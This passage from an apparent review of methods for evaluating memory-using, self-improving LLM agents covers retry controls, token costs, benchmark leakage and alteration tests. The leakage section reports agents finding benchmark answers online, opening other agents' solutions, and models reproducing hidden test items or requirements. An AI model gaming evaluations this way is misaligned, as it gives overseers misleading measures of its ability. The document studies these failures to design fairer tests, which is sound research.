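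Another test by Li and colleagues gives a rough estimate of how much GAIA scores vary by chance. They varied two settings on 45 tasks, but neither changed which stored entries the agent read. The five results, 21, 22, 23, 23 and 26 correct answers, therefore came from effectively the same agent. If $p_i$ is the agent's chance of solving task $i$, the expected gain from a second attempt is the average of $p_i(1-p_i)$. Multiplying that average by the number of tasks, $N$, gives the variance of the number of correct answers between runs. The variance of these five results is 3.5, which implies that a second attempt alone would add about 8 points. With only five runs, the true figure could be anywhere from 3 points to the theoretical maximum of 25. XferAgent's second pass added 11.5 points, which is well inside that range.

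### Measuring what retries are worth

Researchers have to score a retry control by the same rule as the agent with the store. If the agent with the store learns that its last answer was wrong, the control should too, because ruling out an answer helps even without a lesson. Reflexion's comparison on ALFWorld includes an early example of such a control.

*Hippo* (Song, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured retries on four WebArena sites with GPT-5.6 Sol. The agent without a store succeeded in 64.3 percent of attempts and solved 73.6 percent of tasks at least once in eight attempts. Retries helped, but far less than they would have if every task had a 64.3 percent chance of success, in which case eight attempts would have solved nearly all of them. Most of the failures must therefore come from tasks that the agent almost never solves. Song and colleagues conclude that a self-improving agent has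 to beat direct retries under the same feedback and the same definition of success.

The "at least once" score is also useful only if someone can recognize the successful attempt. A programmer with a good set of tests can, but the shop owner who receives three different figures for April revenue can't tell which is correct, so the relevant score for her is the agent's average per attempt.

XferAgent's better evidence comes from an experiment without retries. Li and colleagues built a store from GAIA's validation tasks, froze it and gave the agent one attempt at each of 301 different tasks. Using GPT-5.6 Luna, the agent answered 157 correctly with the store and 145 without it. It scored lower with each of five other stores than with none. Repeated attempts can't explain the 12 extra correct answers, but luck still could.

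### Matching the computation

Researchers were concerned about retries before most experience stores were built. In 2024, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues reported in *AI Agents That Matter* that calling a model up to five times, until its program passed the example tests, did about as well on HumanEval as elaborate agents such as Reflexion and cost less. Later studies have compared whole experience stores with retries, counting every token used.

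The full cost per task of an agent with a store is

$$C = A + R + W + \frac{B}{n}$$

where $A$ is the cost of acting, $R$ the cost of searching the store and reading what it returns, and $W$ the cost of judging episodes and of writing and maintaining entries. $B$ is any one-time cost of building the store, spread over the $n$ tasks that it will serve. A fair control gets $C$ to spend on the task itself.

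In *Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?*, Hajimiri, Aminbeidokhti and colleagues (2026) ran this comparison on 655 WebArena tasks, three times per condition. Agents using Agent Workflow Memory, ReasoningBank or ASI could take up to 10 steps per task. ASI is the follow-up to Agent Workflow Memory and stores skills as programs. The plain agent could take up to 15 steps, and a simple rule removed duplicate text from the web pages it read. The table gives the success rate in percent and the tokens per task in thousands.

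| Agent | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.4-mini | Qwen 3.6-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, 15 steps | 44.8 (74) | 32.7 (90) | 42.1 (96) |
| Agent Workflow Memory | 39.3 (99) | 27.0 (89) | 38.0 (115) |
| ASI | 41.0 (107) | 29.0 (100) | 40.2 (126) |
| ReasoningBank | 39.3 (83) | 24.6 (81) | 37.0 (102) |

The plain agent did best with every model and usually used fewer tokens. Token use was only roughly matched, because Hajimiri and colleagues controlled steps, not tokens, and with GPT-5.4-mini the plain agent used slightly more tokens than two of the others. With Gemini 3 Flash, the stores showed no clear gain even over a plain agent without the extra steps. That agent, limited to 10 steps and reading the full pages, solved about 41.4 percent of the tasks with 73,000 tokens per task, averaging the published results over the four sites. Taking more steps, with the same tokens as the agents with stores,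 raised the plain agent's success rate by about 3 percentage points.

Reading a store can use more tokens than writing and managing it. On the shopping tasks with Gemini 3 Flash, Agent Workflow Memory spent about 6,000 tokens per task on creating and managing workflows. The acting model used 64,500 tokens, versus 48,000 for the plain 10-step agent, largely because the workflows were in the prompt at every step. Using a cheaper model to write entries would not remove the acting model's extra tokens.

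Hajimiri and colleagues note that WebArena tasks are largely self-contained, so stored experience may help more where later tasks need facts from earlier ones. The value of extra steps also depends on how often the agent reaches its step limit. When Song and colleagues raised the limit from 30 steps to 50, GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate rose by only 0.9 points.

To build Song and colleagues' own store, an agent attempts each task eight times in parallel, and a model compares the attempts to write a lesson. Across five WebArena sites, the average success rate per attempt rose from 64.2 to 72.9 percent, while the cost per task rose 12 percent, from $1.93 to $2.17. Both costs cover eight attempts, but the agent without a store made eight only so that the researchers could measure its average, and one attempt costs about $0.24. The learning agent needs all eight to write its lessons, so while it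 is learning it costs about nine times as much as an agent that attempts each task once.

That may still be worthwhile, because the agent could stop learning at some point and then make one attempt per task with a finished store. But the one-time development can take a lot of computation. In *Capability-Driven Self-Evolution of Agent Memory* (2026), 20 rounds of automatic improvement to a memory system used between 69 and 202 million tokens. If a store took 70 million tokens to develop and saved 20,000 on each later task, the savings would equal the tokens used in development after 3,500 tasks.

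*GenericAgent* (2026) reports that an agent's first run of a task is expensive and that repeats cost much less, because the agent follows a stored procedure instead of searching for a route. This saving is an improvement if the agent's score doesn't drop, but a comparison of success rates alone would miss it.

A small test can easily miss a loss of 5 points, so finding "no significant difference" doesn't show that two scores are equal. Researchers should decide beforehand how large a loss they would accept, then check that the margin of error excludes a larger one. *Same-Evidence Reader-Budget Gating for Token-Efficient Agent Memory* describes a rule that shows the model either one or three of five retrieved records, depending on the question. The model answered 61 of 311 questions correctly, compared with 62 when it always read all five, and used 37 percent fewer tokens. The much simpler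 rule of always showing three records did nearly as well, with 60 correct answers.

Tests should also control for the computation spent on organizing a store, and the natural control is to search the raw records directly. *Memory Tax* (He, Zhoubian and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 memory systems with such a search on questions about long interaction histories, using three benchmarks and three models. A system beat plain search with two rounds of retrieval in only 9 of the 99 combinations, and never by more than 3.9 points. The comparison may be somewhat unfair to condensed stores. It matched the share of each store that the model read, not the number of tokens, so a system that had shortened the history could give the model less text.

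### How answers leak

Answers and scores can leak to an agent in several ways. Comparing runs with the agent's store turned on and off cancels out the effect of a leak only if the leak helps both runs equally.

| Path | Does the on/off comparison cancel it? | Check |
|---|---|---|
| The model's training data included the benchmark | Mostly | Changed values, newly made tasks |
| The store holds answers to tasks that return | No | Changed values |
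| The stream contains near-duplicates | No | Duplicate search, one task per template |
| Feedback from the hidden grader enters the store | No | Sealed grader |
| Developers picked the store version on test scores | No | New tasks and new runs |
| Answers are online or left in the environment | Only if both runs find them equally often | Blocked sites, clean environments, log reviews |

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) documents recent cases of benchmarks in training data. The researchers gave four models a few solved examples and a test question, then let them keep writing after the answer. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base then wrote out other questions and answers from the same test. Over many prompts, it reproduced 96 percent of the HumanEval problems word for word, in one case including the misspelling "examble". When the researchers counted every reproduced question as wrong, the model's average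 over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6, and it dropped from first place to last. This correction is harsh because the model could probably have solved some of those questions anyway.

An agent's output can also include rules that appear only in the hidden tests. One task in Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, asks for a harmony in Bach's style. Kimi-K3.1-Pro's output listed the exact vocal ranges that the hidden test checks, although the instructions don't give them. Its output included apparent hidden requirements while solving 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 for its predecessor.

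The on/off comparison cancels most, but not all, of this advantage because both runs use the same model. A model that already knows the answers has little room to improve, so a useful store may appear worthless. An agent could also store a rule it already knew as if it had learned it from experience, then retrieve it on every related task.

Changing the tasks shows how much an agent relies on remembered details. On 89 coding tasks, altered requirements or starting code lowered Kimi-K3.1-Pro's success rate from 83.8 to 68.0 percent and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's from 75.8 to 62.5 percent. Some of the changes may have made the tasks harder, so memorization may not explain the whole drop. *ReplicationBench* (2025), which asks agents to reproduce results from astrophysics papers, checked for memorization more directly by removing the tools for running code and making the agents guess. They got under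 9 percent right, which suggests that memorized results contribute little.

Using newly made tasks keeps a model from relying on remembered answers, but it can still rely on patterns it remembers from similar tasks. *EMemBench* (2026) generates its questions from what each agent did in a game, so there is no fixed list of answers. The paper warns that the program that writes the questions is fixed, and that future models could learn its templates.

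Changing the values is also the best way to check for stored answers. Suppose the shop's agent has saved a note about March revenue, and we change a few March orders before asking again. The agent will give the new figure if it stored the method and the old figure if it stored the answer.

Near-duplicates are harder to rule out because useful experience is always somewhat similar to the new task. Song and colleagues examined 752 searches that their agent made of its store on WebArena. In 363 of them, the store already held a lesson from a task with the same template. One such lesson came from creating a project on the code-hosting site and inviting two members. On the next four similar tasks, the agent succeeded in every attempt, while the agent without a store never succeeded. A study should therefore report the gain separately for tasks with and without a near-duplicate in the store.

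Software can find many of these related tasks. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compares 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 benchmark tasks by looking for identical passages, retrieving near-duplicates and assessing similarity of meaning. The same methods would work for comparing an agent's stored experience with its test tasks.

Song and colleagues' WebArena results also depend on feedback from the grader. After each task, their judge sees the correct answer and writes a diagnosis, which can contain parts of that answer, for the model that writes the lessons. This feedback could help on later tasks with the same answer or scoring rules. It probably isn't the main reason for the gain, because Agent Workflow Memory and ReasoningBank received the same information and scored within 0.2 points of the agent without a store. On SWE-bench Verified, the judge saw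 neither the correct repair nor the official result, and the score still rose from 81.5 to 88.5 percent. A sealed grader, which runs where the agent can't reach it and releases its scores only after the run, rules out this kind of help.

When a developer uses test scores to choose among versions of a memory store, the choice leaks information about the test, even if the agent never sees a grade. *Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses* (2026) guards against this with 86 test tasks that the memory-writing agent never reads. The researchers scored all versions on these tasks after all runs had ended.

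An agent with a web browser may find the answers online. *Glasseek* (2026) describes research agents that retrieved benchmark answers from the web or opened other agents' solutions to the same questions, and adds safeguards to the test software to block this. The same risk applies to XferAgent's three passes, since the agents could search the web and GAIA publishes the answers to its validation tasks. I know of no evidence that they did so. A store can make a leak worse, because an agent that finds an answer page once can save the page's address for later questions.

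Leaks inside the environment work the same way. In Continual Learning Bench's software domain, for example, agents could see later repairs and grading tests. Restoring the environment before every task prevents an agent from finding files left by an earlier episode, and evaluators can check the logs to see whether it searched for them.

### When agents judge their own episodes

If the agent has no access to the grader, it has to get feedback elsewhere. In the early 1980s, a program called EURISKO revised its own problem-solving rules, but according to Ren and colleagues, it relied heavily on its user to interpret the results and remove unproductive rules. Today's agents can use error messages, test results or corrections from users, but they have to judge their own work when none of these exist.

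An official grader doesn't always give an agent better feedback to learn from. Song and colleagues had a model review 7,937 attempts that WebArena's grader had accepted, and it flagged 412 as successes for the wrong reasons. Two people checked a sample and confirmed 86 of the 94 flagged attempts in it. In 345 of the 412, the agent had given no answer. Many of the tasks had "N/A" as the correct answer, and the grader counted a missing answer as a match. An agent that stores such an episode as a success may learn to give up early.

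*S³Gym* (2026) tests agents that have only their own judgment of how well they are doing. Seven models played seven text-based games, including Minesweeper, Tetris and Snake. Each model played 30 practice episodes and, with each move, estimated the reward it would earn. The software recorded the true rewards but hid them from the model. Between episodes, the model kept either its raw history with its reward estimates or a summary of lessons. After every three practice episodes, it played three test episodes with new random seeds, usually under stricter rules. In Snake, for example, a collision did nothing during practice but ended the game in the test. The model stored nothing from the test episodes.

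The models' judgments were only partly reliable. In a chess puzzle that requires keeping track of many pieces, they correctly judged whether a move had earned any reward only 50 percent of the time. In Snake and a version of Plants vs. Zombies, they were right 88 percent of the time, but most moves in those games earned nothing, which makes it easy to be right.

How accurately a model judged its practice episodes barely predicted how much it improved. Across all the games, the correlation between a model's accuracy in judging a block of episodes and its change in score at the next test was −0.01. Each change compares two averages of only three games, so chance could hide a modest link. But there were nearly a thousand such blocks, so a strong link would probably have shown up. ReasoningBank also found, in simulations, that a less accurate judge made little difference. However, ACE's losses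 on financial labeling show that a lack of good feedback can still do harm.

Whether the agent stored summaries or raw history of its practice made a large difference in some games, but neither was generally better. Summaries led to more sustained improvement in 25 of the 49 combinations of model and game, raw history in 21, and three were ties. In Minesweeper, Gemini 2.5 Flash's average test score was 0.44 with summaries and 0.06 with raw history. In Plants vs. Zombies, GPT-5.5's average was 33.5 with summaries and 44.0 with raw history, perhaps because the summaries left out details of timing and position.

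These comparisons are easier to interpret than the study's main measure of improvement. That measure adds up how far the score rises above its starting level over the 30 practice episodes and ignores every fall below it, so an agent that learns nothing will get a positive result by luck. If its test scores have a standard deviation of $s$, the expected result is about $15s$. In Plants vs. Zombies, a standard deviation of 3 points would produce about 44, and 7 of the 14 published results for that game are lower than that. Testing each model just as often without its practice history would show how much of the measured improvement is luck.

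## Whether the agent uses what it has stored

A fair comparison can show that an agent does better with a store than without one, but not that the agent acts on the content of the entries. A page of lessons might make a model more careful even if the model follows none of them, much as irrelevant text made the driving agent brake earlier.

An alteration test directly checks whether the agent uses what it has stored. The researcher changes the stored content, keeps the model, the task and the rest of the prompt the same, and sees whether the agent's behavior changes. Suppose the shop's agent has stored the note "leave out status 9", and the researcher changes the 9 to a 7 before asking about April's revenue. If the agent now counts the canceled orders (status 9) and leaves out those with status 7, it is following the note. If its answer stays the same, it either ignored the note or worked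 out the right code from the database.

Counting the stored items an agent opens, as in the board-game experiments described later, takes less work, but an agent can read an entry without acting on it. In *When Does Memory Help?*, the retrieved text contained the correct, current value in 55 test episodes, and the agent acted on that value in only 30 of them.

### Altering trajectories and lessons

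In *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers*, Zhao and colleagues ran alteration tests on four systems, using 13 models and nine benchmarks. Three of the systems, ExpeL, G-Memory and Dynamic Cheatsheet, give the agent both raw trajectories and condensed lessons. Dynamic Cheatsheet does this by keeping a short, regularly edited list of tips and code fragments and also retrieving past answers. The fourth, ReasoningBank, supplies only lessons.

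| Alteration | Trajectories | Lessons |
|---|---|---|
| Empty | Steps deleted, heading kept | Lessons deleted, heading kept |
| Shuffle | Steps in random order | – |
| Irrelevant | Trajectories from unrelated tasks | General remarks about subjects such as art |
| Corrupt | – | Some words replaced with error markers |
| Filler | – | Strings of symbols |

On tasks that involve acting, altering the trajectories usually lowered performance a lot. With GPT-5.2, G-Memory solved 75.4 percent of the household chores in ALFWorld, but only 47.0 percent after the researchers shuffled the steps of the trajectories it had collected itself. With Qwen3-235B, it solved 78.4 percent normally and 47.8 percent with irrelevant reference trajectories. When the researchers replaced its lessons with symbols, it still solved 77.6 percent, one task fewer out of 134.

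Lessons mattered little in most of the other tests too. Claude Sonnet 4.6 with ExpeL scored 53 on HotpotQA with its original lessons and between 47 and 56 with altered ones. Among six Qwen3 models, the larger ones solved more tasks but were no more sensitive to changes in the lessons, even though each model had written its own.

With Gemini 2.5 Flash, removing ReasoningBank's lessons lowered the success rate on all four WebArena sites tested, but corrupting them or replacing them with irrelevant text or symbols made little difference. Part of ReasoningBank's gain may therefore come from having some text where the lessons would go, regardless of its content.

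However, these tests could easily miss a moderate effect. The HotpotQA test had 100 questions, so each score has a standard error of about 5 points. In the original ExpeL experiment, insights raised the score on that benchmark by 8 points, so an agent could lose much of that benefit without a clear drop in its score.

The "corrupt" alteration was also mild. In the published example, it replaced a few words with visible markers such as "[CORRUPTED_561]" and left most of the advice readable, so an agent could still have followed it. The irrelevant and filler versions are better evidence that the agents ignored the content because they don't have this problem.

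*Can an LLM dream?* (2026) reports that false details reduced an agent's recall more than unrelated text did. The agent rewrites a text memory every night, and the researchers corrupted some of the material before the rewrite. When they inserted passages from *Moby-Dick*, the model flagged the corruption, and after nine nights one memory held 112 notes about it. When they inserted false details instead, the memory held one such note. With 40 percent of the material corrupted, recall fell overnight by 14 points with the *Moby-Dick* passages and by 21 with the false details, compared with 8 when nothing was corrupted. An alteration test should therefore include false entries that look real, like the wrong status code in the shop's note.

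### Why an agent might ignore a lesson

Zhao and colleagues tested three explanations for the weak effect of lessons. One is that many lessons are vague or don't fit the task. The researchers looked at WebArena tasks that an agent had solved without lessons and failed with them. With Qwen3-14B, the lessons had distracted the agent from its goal in 61 to 87 percent of these failures, depending on the site. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, distraction was the most common problem on the shopping site. On the map site, half the failures came from the agent jumping to conclusions.

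In one case, a user asked how much refund to expect for a canceled order. One of the agent's stored lessons was not to open an order's details if the total was already visible. The agent followed it and reported a total of $2,126.32, which the evaluator failed as incomplete. Without the lessons, the agent opened the details of a different order, listed the subtotal and shipping, and passed with a total of $365.42.

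This agent didn't ignore its lesson, so cases like this are more useful for explaining why lessons can do harm than for explaining why changing them has little effect. The researchers looked only at tasks that had gone from success to failure, so these cases also can't show how common the harm is.

Another explanation is that models give lessons too little weight. Zhao and colleagues used integrated gradients, a method that estimates how strongly each part of a prompt influences the output. In Qwen3 models running ExpeL on ALFWorld, the lessons had little influence in any layer of the network, the stored trajectories had more, and the record of the current episode dominated the later layers. But the researchers measured this just before the agent's final action. If a lesson had shaped the agent's plan at the first step, the method would attribute most of that lesson's influence to the record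 of the current episode.

The third explanation is that some tasks don't require experience. Qwen3-32B with ExpeL scored 62 and 48 on two sets of questions that combine facts from several Wikipedia articles. Including those scores and the ones after various alterations to its trajectories or lessons, the range was 62 to 65 on the first set and 43 to 48 on the second. Even altering the trajectories made little difference, probably because the model already knew the answers or could look them up without help.

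### Whether the agent needed the lesson

This last explanation suggests that ignoring a lesson can often be harmless. A model that already knows to check an order's status loses nothing by skipping a lesson that tells it to. Lessons that a model wrote itself are especially likely to be redundant, since it could often produce the same advice again.

*Rethinking Experience Utilization in Self-Evolving Language Model Agents* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, partly supports this. In the study, models received stored entries only when they requested them while reasoning. With ReasoningBank, GPT-5.2 made almost no requests on any of three benchmarks, while the much smaller Qwen3-32B averaged 2.17 per ALFWorld task. The large model Kimi-K2.5 averaged 1.14, so capability isn't the only factor.

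When models did request stored entries, the content helped. The researchers tested two models that made such requests relatively often, using two memory systems and three benchmarks. Returning an empty result instead of the entries lowered the score in all 12 combinations, by between 1 and 8 points. Many of these drops are small, but it is unlikely that all 12 scores fell by chance. Half of the combinations used ReasoningBank, which stores condensed lessons, so agents do sometimes rely on such lessons.

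A model can also be influenced by stored experience it wouldn't have requested. GPT-5.2 almost never requested entries from G-Memory on ALFWorld, yet shuffled trajectories lowered its score there by 28 points when the software put them in the prompt automatically. The shuffled trajectories may have misled a model that would have done well with none, so the drop doesn't show that the original ones were necessary.

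Redundancy doesn't obviously explain the 25 episodes in *When Does Memory Help?* in which the agent failed to act on a correct value in its prompt. A model can't know a current value from its training, so the value in the prompt would be redundant only if the agent could find it elsewhere.

### Experience from the wrong tasks and from failures

A store is less likely to be redundant for small models because they have more to learn from it. In *Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agents*, Ferraz, Deffayet and colleagues (2026) tested such models on ALFWorld and on ScienceWorld, a text simulation of school science experiments. They divided the tasks into easy and hard types and tested the agents on the hard ones, swapping the whole store between tests. The matched store held trajectories a scripted program had produced on other hard tasks, and the mismatched store held only trajectories from easy tasks.

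The table shows the percentage of hard tasks that Ministral 3-8B solved as released and after fine-tuning on easy tasks with retrieved trajectories in the prompt. Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, but the weights stayed fixed during these tests.

| Store | ALFWorld, as released | ALFWorld, fine-tuned | ScienceWorld, as released | ScienceWorld, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matched | 44.3 | 91.8 | 20.3 | 47.9 |
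| Matched, five trajectories per task type | 36.1 | 83.6 | 22.9 | 54.7 |
| Mismatched | 8.7 | 41.5 | 15.6 | 9.4 |
| Own first attempts | 0.0 | 60.7 | 7.8 | 4.7 |
| Empty | 0.0 | 30.6 | 4.7 | 3.1 |

On ALFWorld, the released model used the content of its store. Matched and mismatched trajectories had the same format, but the model had five times as many successes with the matched ones. Five relevant examples per task type helped far more than 1,748 examples of the wrong types. The model still did somewhat better with the mismatched store than with an empty one, perhaps because any trajectory shows which commands the environment accepts.

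The fine-tuned model solved twice as many ALFWorld tasks with the agent's own attempts in the store as with an empty store, even though all of the stored attempts had failed. An extra attempt can't explain this, since Ferraz and colleagues counted only the second attempt. The fine-tuned model solves 31 percent of these tasks with no store, so the stored attempts, which all failed, apparently came from the model before fine-tuning. They also came from the test tasks themselves, so even a failed search could show where an object was. The result is therefore evidence of improvement when the same tasks return. It did not carry over to ScienceWorld, where adding the agent's own attempts to the matched store lowered the fine-tuned model's score from 47.9 to 29.7 percent.

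Training a model to use a store can make it perform worse when the store is empty. With an empty store, the model fine-tuned with trajectories in its prompt solved 3.1 percent of the hard ScienceWorld tasks, while a version fine-tuned on the same easy tasks without trajectories solved 14.6 percent.

### Reliance is not the same as benefit

Luo, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Success Rate*, separate two effects of altering a store. Suppose an agent attempts $n$ tasks with the original store and again with the altered one. If $b$ tasks go from success to failure and $c$ go from failure to success, then

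$$D = \frac{b-c}{n}, \qquad \rho = \frac{b+c}{n}$$

$D$ is the net loss from the alteration and $\rho$ is the share of outcomes that changed. In one test, a simulated robot had to pick out a remembered color from three. Replacing stored records with records of a different color turned 19 successes into failures and 12 failures into successes, out of 193 outcomes. The success rate fell by only 3.6 points ($D$), although 31 outcomes, or 16 percent, changed ($\rho$).

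Some outcomes also change by chance. If an agent solves a task with probability $p$ on every attempt, two runs with the same store will have different outcomes with probability $2p(1-p)$, which is one half when $p$ is 0.5. Luo and colleagues measured this in another robot test by repeating identical instructions, and about 27 percent of outcomes changed. Researchers therefore need to run the agent twice with the unaltered store to measure how large $\rho$ is from chance alone.

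Even a change beyond this level doesn't prove that the agent used the stored fact. To check, the researchers replaced some records with others that contained the same fact. Over 388 pairs of attempts at the color task, records with a different color changed 14.2 percent of outcomes, and records with the same color changed 13.1 percent. Altering the last digit of the stored numbers changed 11.9 percent, while exact copies changed none. Almost any change to the records could therefore affect what the robot did, and there was no clear sign that it used the stored color. The robot performed barely better than chance, and it had little need for the stored color because it saw the color again before choosing.

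In a second task, the robot had to remember which of several closed drawers held an object, and a simple scripted program chose the drawer from the stored records. Replacing the records with others that named the same drawer changed none of 401 decisions, while using records that named a different drawer changed all 401. This shows that the program relied on the specific drawer named in the records. A language model would rarely be this consistent, but the same comparison can test whether it relies on a stored fact.

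Reliance this strong can still be harmful. If the shop's agent follows the altered note about status 7, it will get every revenue question wrong. Measuring the benefit still requires a baseline without the store.

A useful agent must also recognize when a correct entry doesn't apply. *MemHarness* (2026) tests this with 2,000 examples from ALFWorld and an online shopping simulation, keeping the entry fixed and changing the situation. In one example, the stored advice is to buy a product once its options are selected, but the edited page shows a price above the user's $50 limit. The paper's own agent rejects the advice and goes back to the search page.

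### Tracing answers to the agent's own evidence

In *AstronautBench*, Yu and Tian (2026) ask an agent to show where it learned each fact. The agent plays *Outer Wilds*, a 2019 video game about exploring a small solar system. After 22 minutes, the sun explodes and the world resets, so nothing carries over except what the player has learned. Much of the player's progress depends on this knowledge. For example, to get through the electrical layer around one planet's core, the player must know to ride inside a jellyfish.

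Each loop is an episode, and Yu and Tian score the agent in three ways after every one:

- Progress is the number of places the agent has reached and the number of "rumor facts" it has revealed in the game's log.
- Knowledge is the number of correct answers to 164 questions based on the game's wiki.
- Grounding is the number of correct answers that the agent can support with evidence from its own play. It must cite the loop, the video frames and its position, and two language models judge whether that evidence shows the answer.

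Grounding helps separate learning from what the model already knew. A model may have read about *Outer Wilds* during training and could answer that the sun explodes after about 22 minutes without having observed it. That answer would count as knowledge, but the agent would struggle to find frames that support it. The overall score adds a point for a correct answer with supporting frames and subtracts one for a correct answer without them.

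The table shows results for an agent running on GPT-6.1 Sol with a store of written records. The two figures for supported answers come from the two judges, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon. The other columns use only GPT-6.1 Sol's judgments.

| Loop | Correct answers | Supported answers | Newly correct | Newly correct, citing only earlier loops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 18 / 19 | 24 | – |
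| 2 | 27 | 17 / 16 | 5 | 1 |
| 3 | 34 | 21 / 25 | 9 | 1 |
| 4 | 36 | 23 / 26 | 4 | 3 |
| 5 | 40 | 25 / 26 | 6 | 4 |
| 6 | 38 | 24 / 26 | 1 | 1 |
| 7 | 39 | 25 / 28 | 5 | 2 |
| 8 | 44 | 26 / 30 | 5 | 2 |

Between the first and last loops, the agent gained 20 correct answers but only 8 to 11 supported ones, so counting correct answers alone would make its improvement look about twice as large. Its progress was also uneven, as it revealed nine rumor facts by loop 3 and none afterwards, while the number of places it had reached rose from 44 to 57.

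After loop 3, 12 of the 21 newly correct answers cited only evidence from earlier loops. The agent may have made better use of old records, but chance probably contributed. The newly correct answers add up to 59, but only 44 were correct at the end, so the agent must have gone from a correct answer to a wrong one at least 15 times. Some later gains could be questions it happened to answer correctly once.

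The Gemini 4 Argon agent went from one correct answer to 13 or 14, of which 6 to 11 were supported. The GPT-6.1 Sol agent reached 57 places and revealed nine rumor facts with the written records, compared with 47 places and six facts without them. The comparison isn't a clean test of the store, because Yu and Tian ran each condition once and told only the agents with records that they would face the questions.

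Grounding is also an imperfect test of where knowledge came from. An agent may learn something by playing and then cite the wrong frames, or the judge may reject frames that show the right object but not its name. A model could also have learned an answer in training and then find frames that support it. Asking the questions before the first loop, with no citations required, would measure what the model could already answer. An alteration test could then check the supported answers by removing the cited frames and any records made from them, and asking again. If the agent still gives the same answer, the answer didn't depend on that evidence.

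## How accumulated experience makes agents worse, and tested repairs

An agent that relies on its stored experience will also rely on entries that are wrong, too general or out of date. The map-distance formula that misled agents on WebArena, for example, entered the store after a lucky success. Studies from 2025 and 2026 trace several ways this damage develops, and most also test a repair.

### Copied errors

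Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, ran three agents through 1,200 to 2,392 tasks each. One wrote code to answer questions about hospital records, one planned a car's path three seconds ahead, and one identified attacks in network traffic. For each task, the agent retrieved one to four similar past tasks and used their stored outputs as examples.

The more closely a new task resembled a retrieved one, the more closely the agent's output resembled the stored output. This helps when the stored output is correct, but the agent tends to repeat the error when it is wrong. If the software then saves the new episode, later tasks can retrieve the same error from both the old episode and the new one.

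To measure this effect, the researchers compared the driving agent with a version that was given the correct path for each past case it retrieved. When the agent saved every episode, the gap between the two versions widened during the run. Both versions retrieved the same cases, so differences in retrieval can't explain the gap.

A stored success can also mislead an agent. Song and colleagues describe a case from an early version of their WebArena agent. A task asked which projects with more than 100 stars a user had contributed to. There were none, so the correct answer was "N/A", and the agent saved a lesson to answer "N/A" when no project passes the threshold. On three similar tasks it then answered "N/A" and failed in all 24 attempts, although suitable projects existed. A later version, which ignored lucky successes and hid the correct answer from the model that writes lessons, succeeded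 in all 24. We can't tell from this case which change helped.

Filtering is the obvious repair. Xiong and colleagues tried two filters for new episodes, one based on a language model's judgment and one based on the correct answer. They also tried deleting records according to later results. If the agent has retrieved a record $f$ times, and $f$ exceeds a minimum $n$, the software deletes it when

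$$\frac{1}{f}\sum_{m=1}^{f} s_m \le \beta$$

where $s_m$ is the score on the $m$-th task that used the record and $\beta$ is a threshold. The 2026 version of the paper describes these later scores as free quality labels, since the agent has to do the later tasks anyway. The table shows success rates in percent.

| What the store keeps | Hospital records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
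| Only the 100 or 180 starting examples | 16.9 | 40.5 | 60.3 |
| Every episode | 13.0 | 32.5 | 60.0 |
| Episodes that a model approves | 31.4 | 37.0 | 60.7 |
| The same, with deletion by later results | 32.0 | 34.0 | 53.1 |
| Episodes that pass a check against the correct answer | 38.9 | 50.9 | 63.3 |
| The same, with deletion by later results | 42.7 | 51.8 | 67.7 |

The hospital and driving agents performed worse when they saved every episode than when they added none. Deleting records helped all three agents when the scores were based on correct answers, but it hurt two of them when a model did the scoring, probably because the model's mistakes caused useful records to be deleted. ReasoningBank was less sensitive to its judge's accuracy, perhaps because it stores general advice, while these agents copy specific outputs.

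Even with better scoring, the deletion rule could still remove useful records. Suppose the agent answers certain hard questions correctly 10 percent of the time without a record and 30 percent of the time with it. The record triples the success rate, but with a threshold of 0.5 the software will delete it. Comparing the later scores with the scores the agent gets without the store on the same tasks would avoid this mistake, but would require extra attempts.

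### Overbroad lessons

A lesson can be right for the task it came from and wrong for another that looks similar. In the shop, the lesson "amounts are in cents" holds for the order table but may not hold for a table of supplier invoices.

*When Should Agents Remember?* (Tang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) measured how adding individual lessons to an agent's prompt affected its performance on different groups of tasks. Many lessons raised scores on new tasks of the intended kind but lowered them on boundary cases, which are similar tasks where the lesson doesn't apply. Vague lessons did the most harm. Stating more narrowly when a lesson applies often reduced the harm and kept the benefit.

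Their repair tries to refute each lesson before storing it. The agent has to write the lesson as a hypothesis that specifies when it applies, what to do, what effect to expect and how to check that effect. The agent then runs with and without the lesson on 8 tasks where it should help, 16 designed to make it fail, and 16 that the agent can already solve. The software stores the lesson only if

$$\hat G \ge 0.03, \qquad \hat P_{\text{fail}} \le 0.05, \qquad \hat D_{\text{reg}} \le 0.01$$

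Here $\hat G$ is the average gain on the 8 tasks, $\hat P_{\text{fail}}$ is the share of the designed counterexamples on which the lesson fails, and $\hat D_{\text{reg}}$ is the average loss on tasks the agent could already solve. If a lesson helps but fails in an identifiable kind of situation, the agent may narrow the lesson's scope once and retest it.

In one run, the system stored 104 of 380 candidate lessons. It rejected another 101 that had improved results on the intended tasks enough to pass a check for gain alone. On average, these lessons failed on 23 percent of the designed counterexamples.

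When Tang and colleagues removed the counterexamples from the procedure, the share of stored lessons that did harm rose from 3.6 to 10.6 percent. The success rate fell from 39.8 to 37.4 percent on WebArena and from 78.8 to 75.8 percent on AppWorld. Success rates were lower still when a language model decided which lessons to store without these tests, at 36.7 percent on WebArena and 74.1 percent on AppWorld. The differences in task success are only a few points, but testing lessons consistently worked better than judging them by reading.

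The procedure requires many attempts. Testing one lesson on 40 tasks, with and without it, takes 80 attempts, and the system may propose three lessons per episode. A fair retry control would therefore get up to 240 extra attempts for each finished task. The procedure also requires tasks that a program can check.

### Build-up over hundreds of tasks

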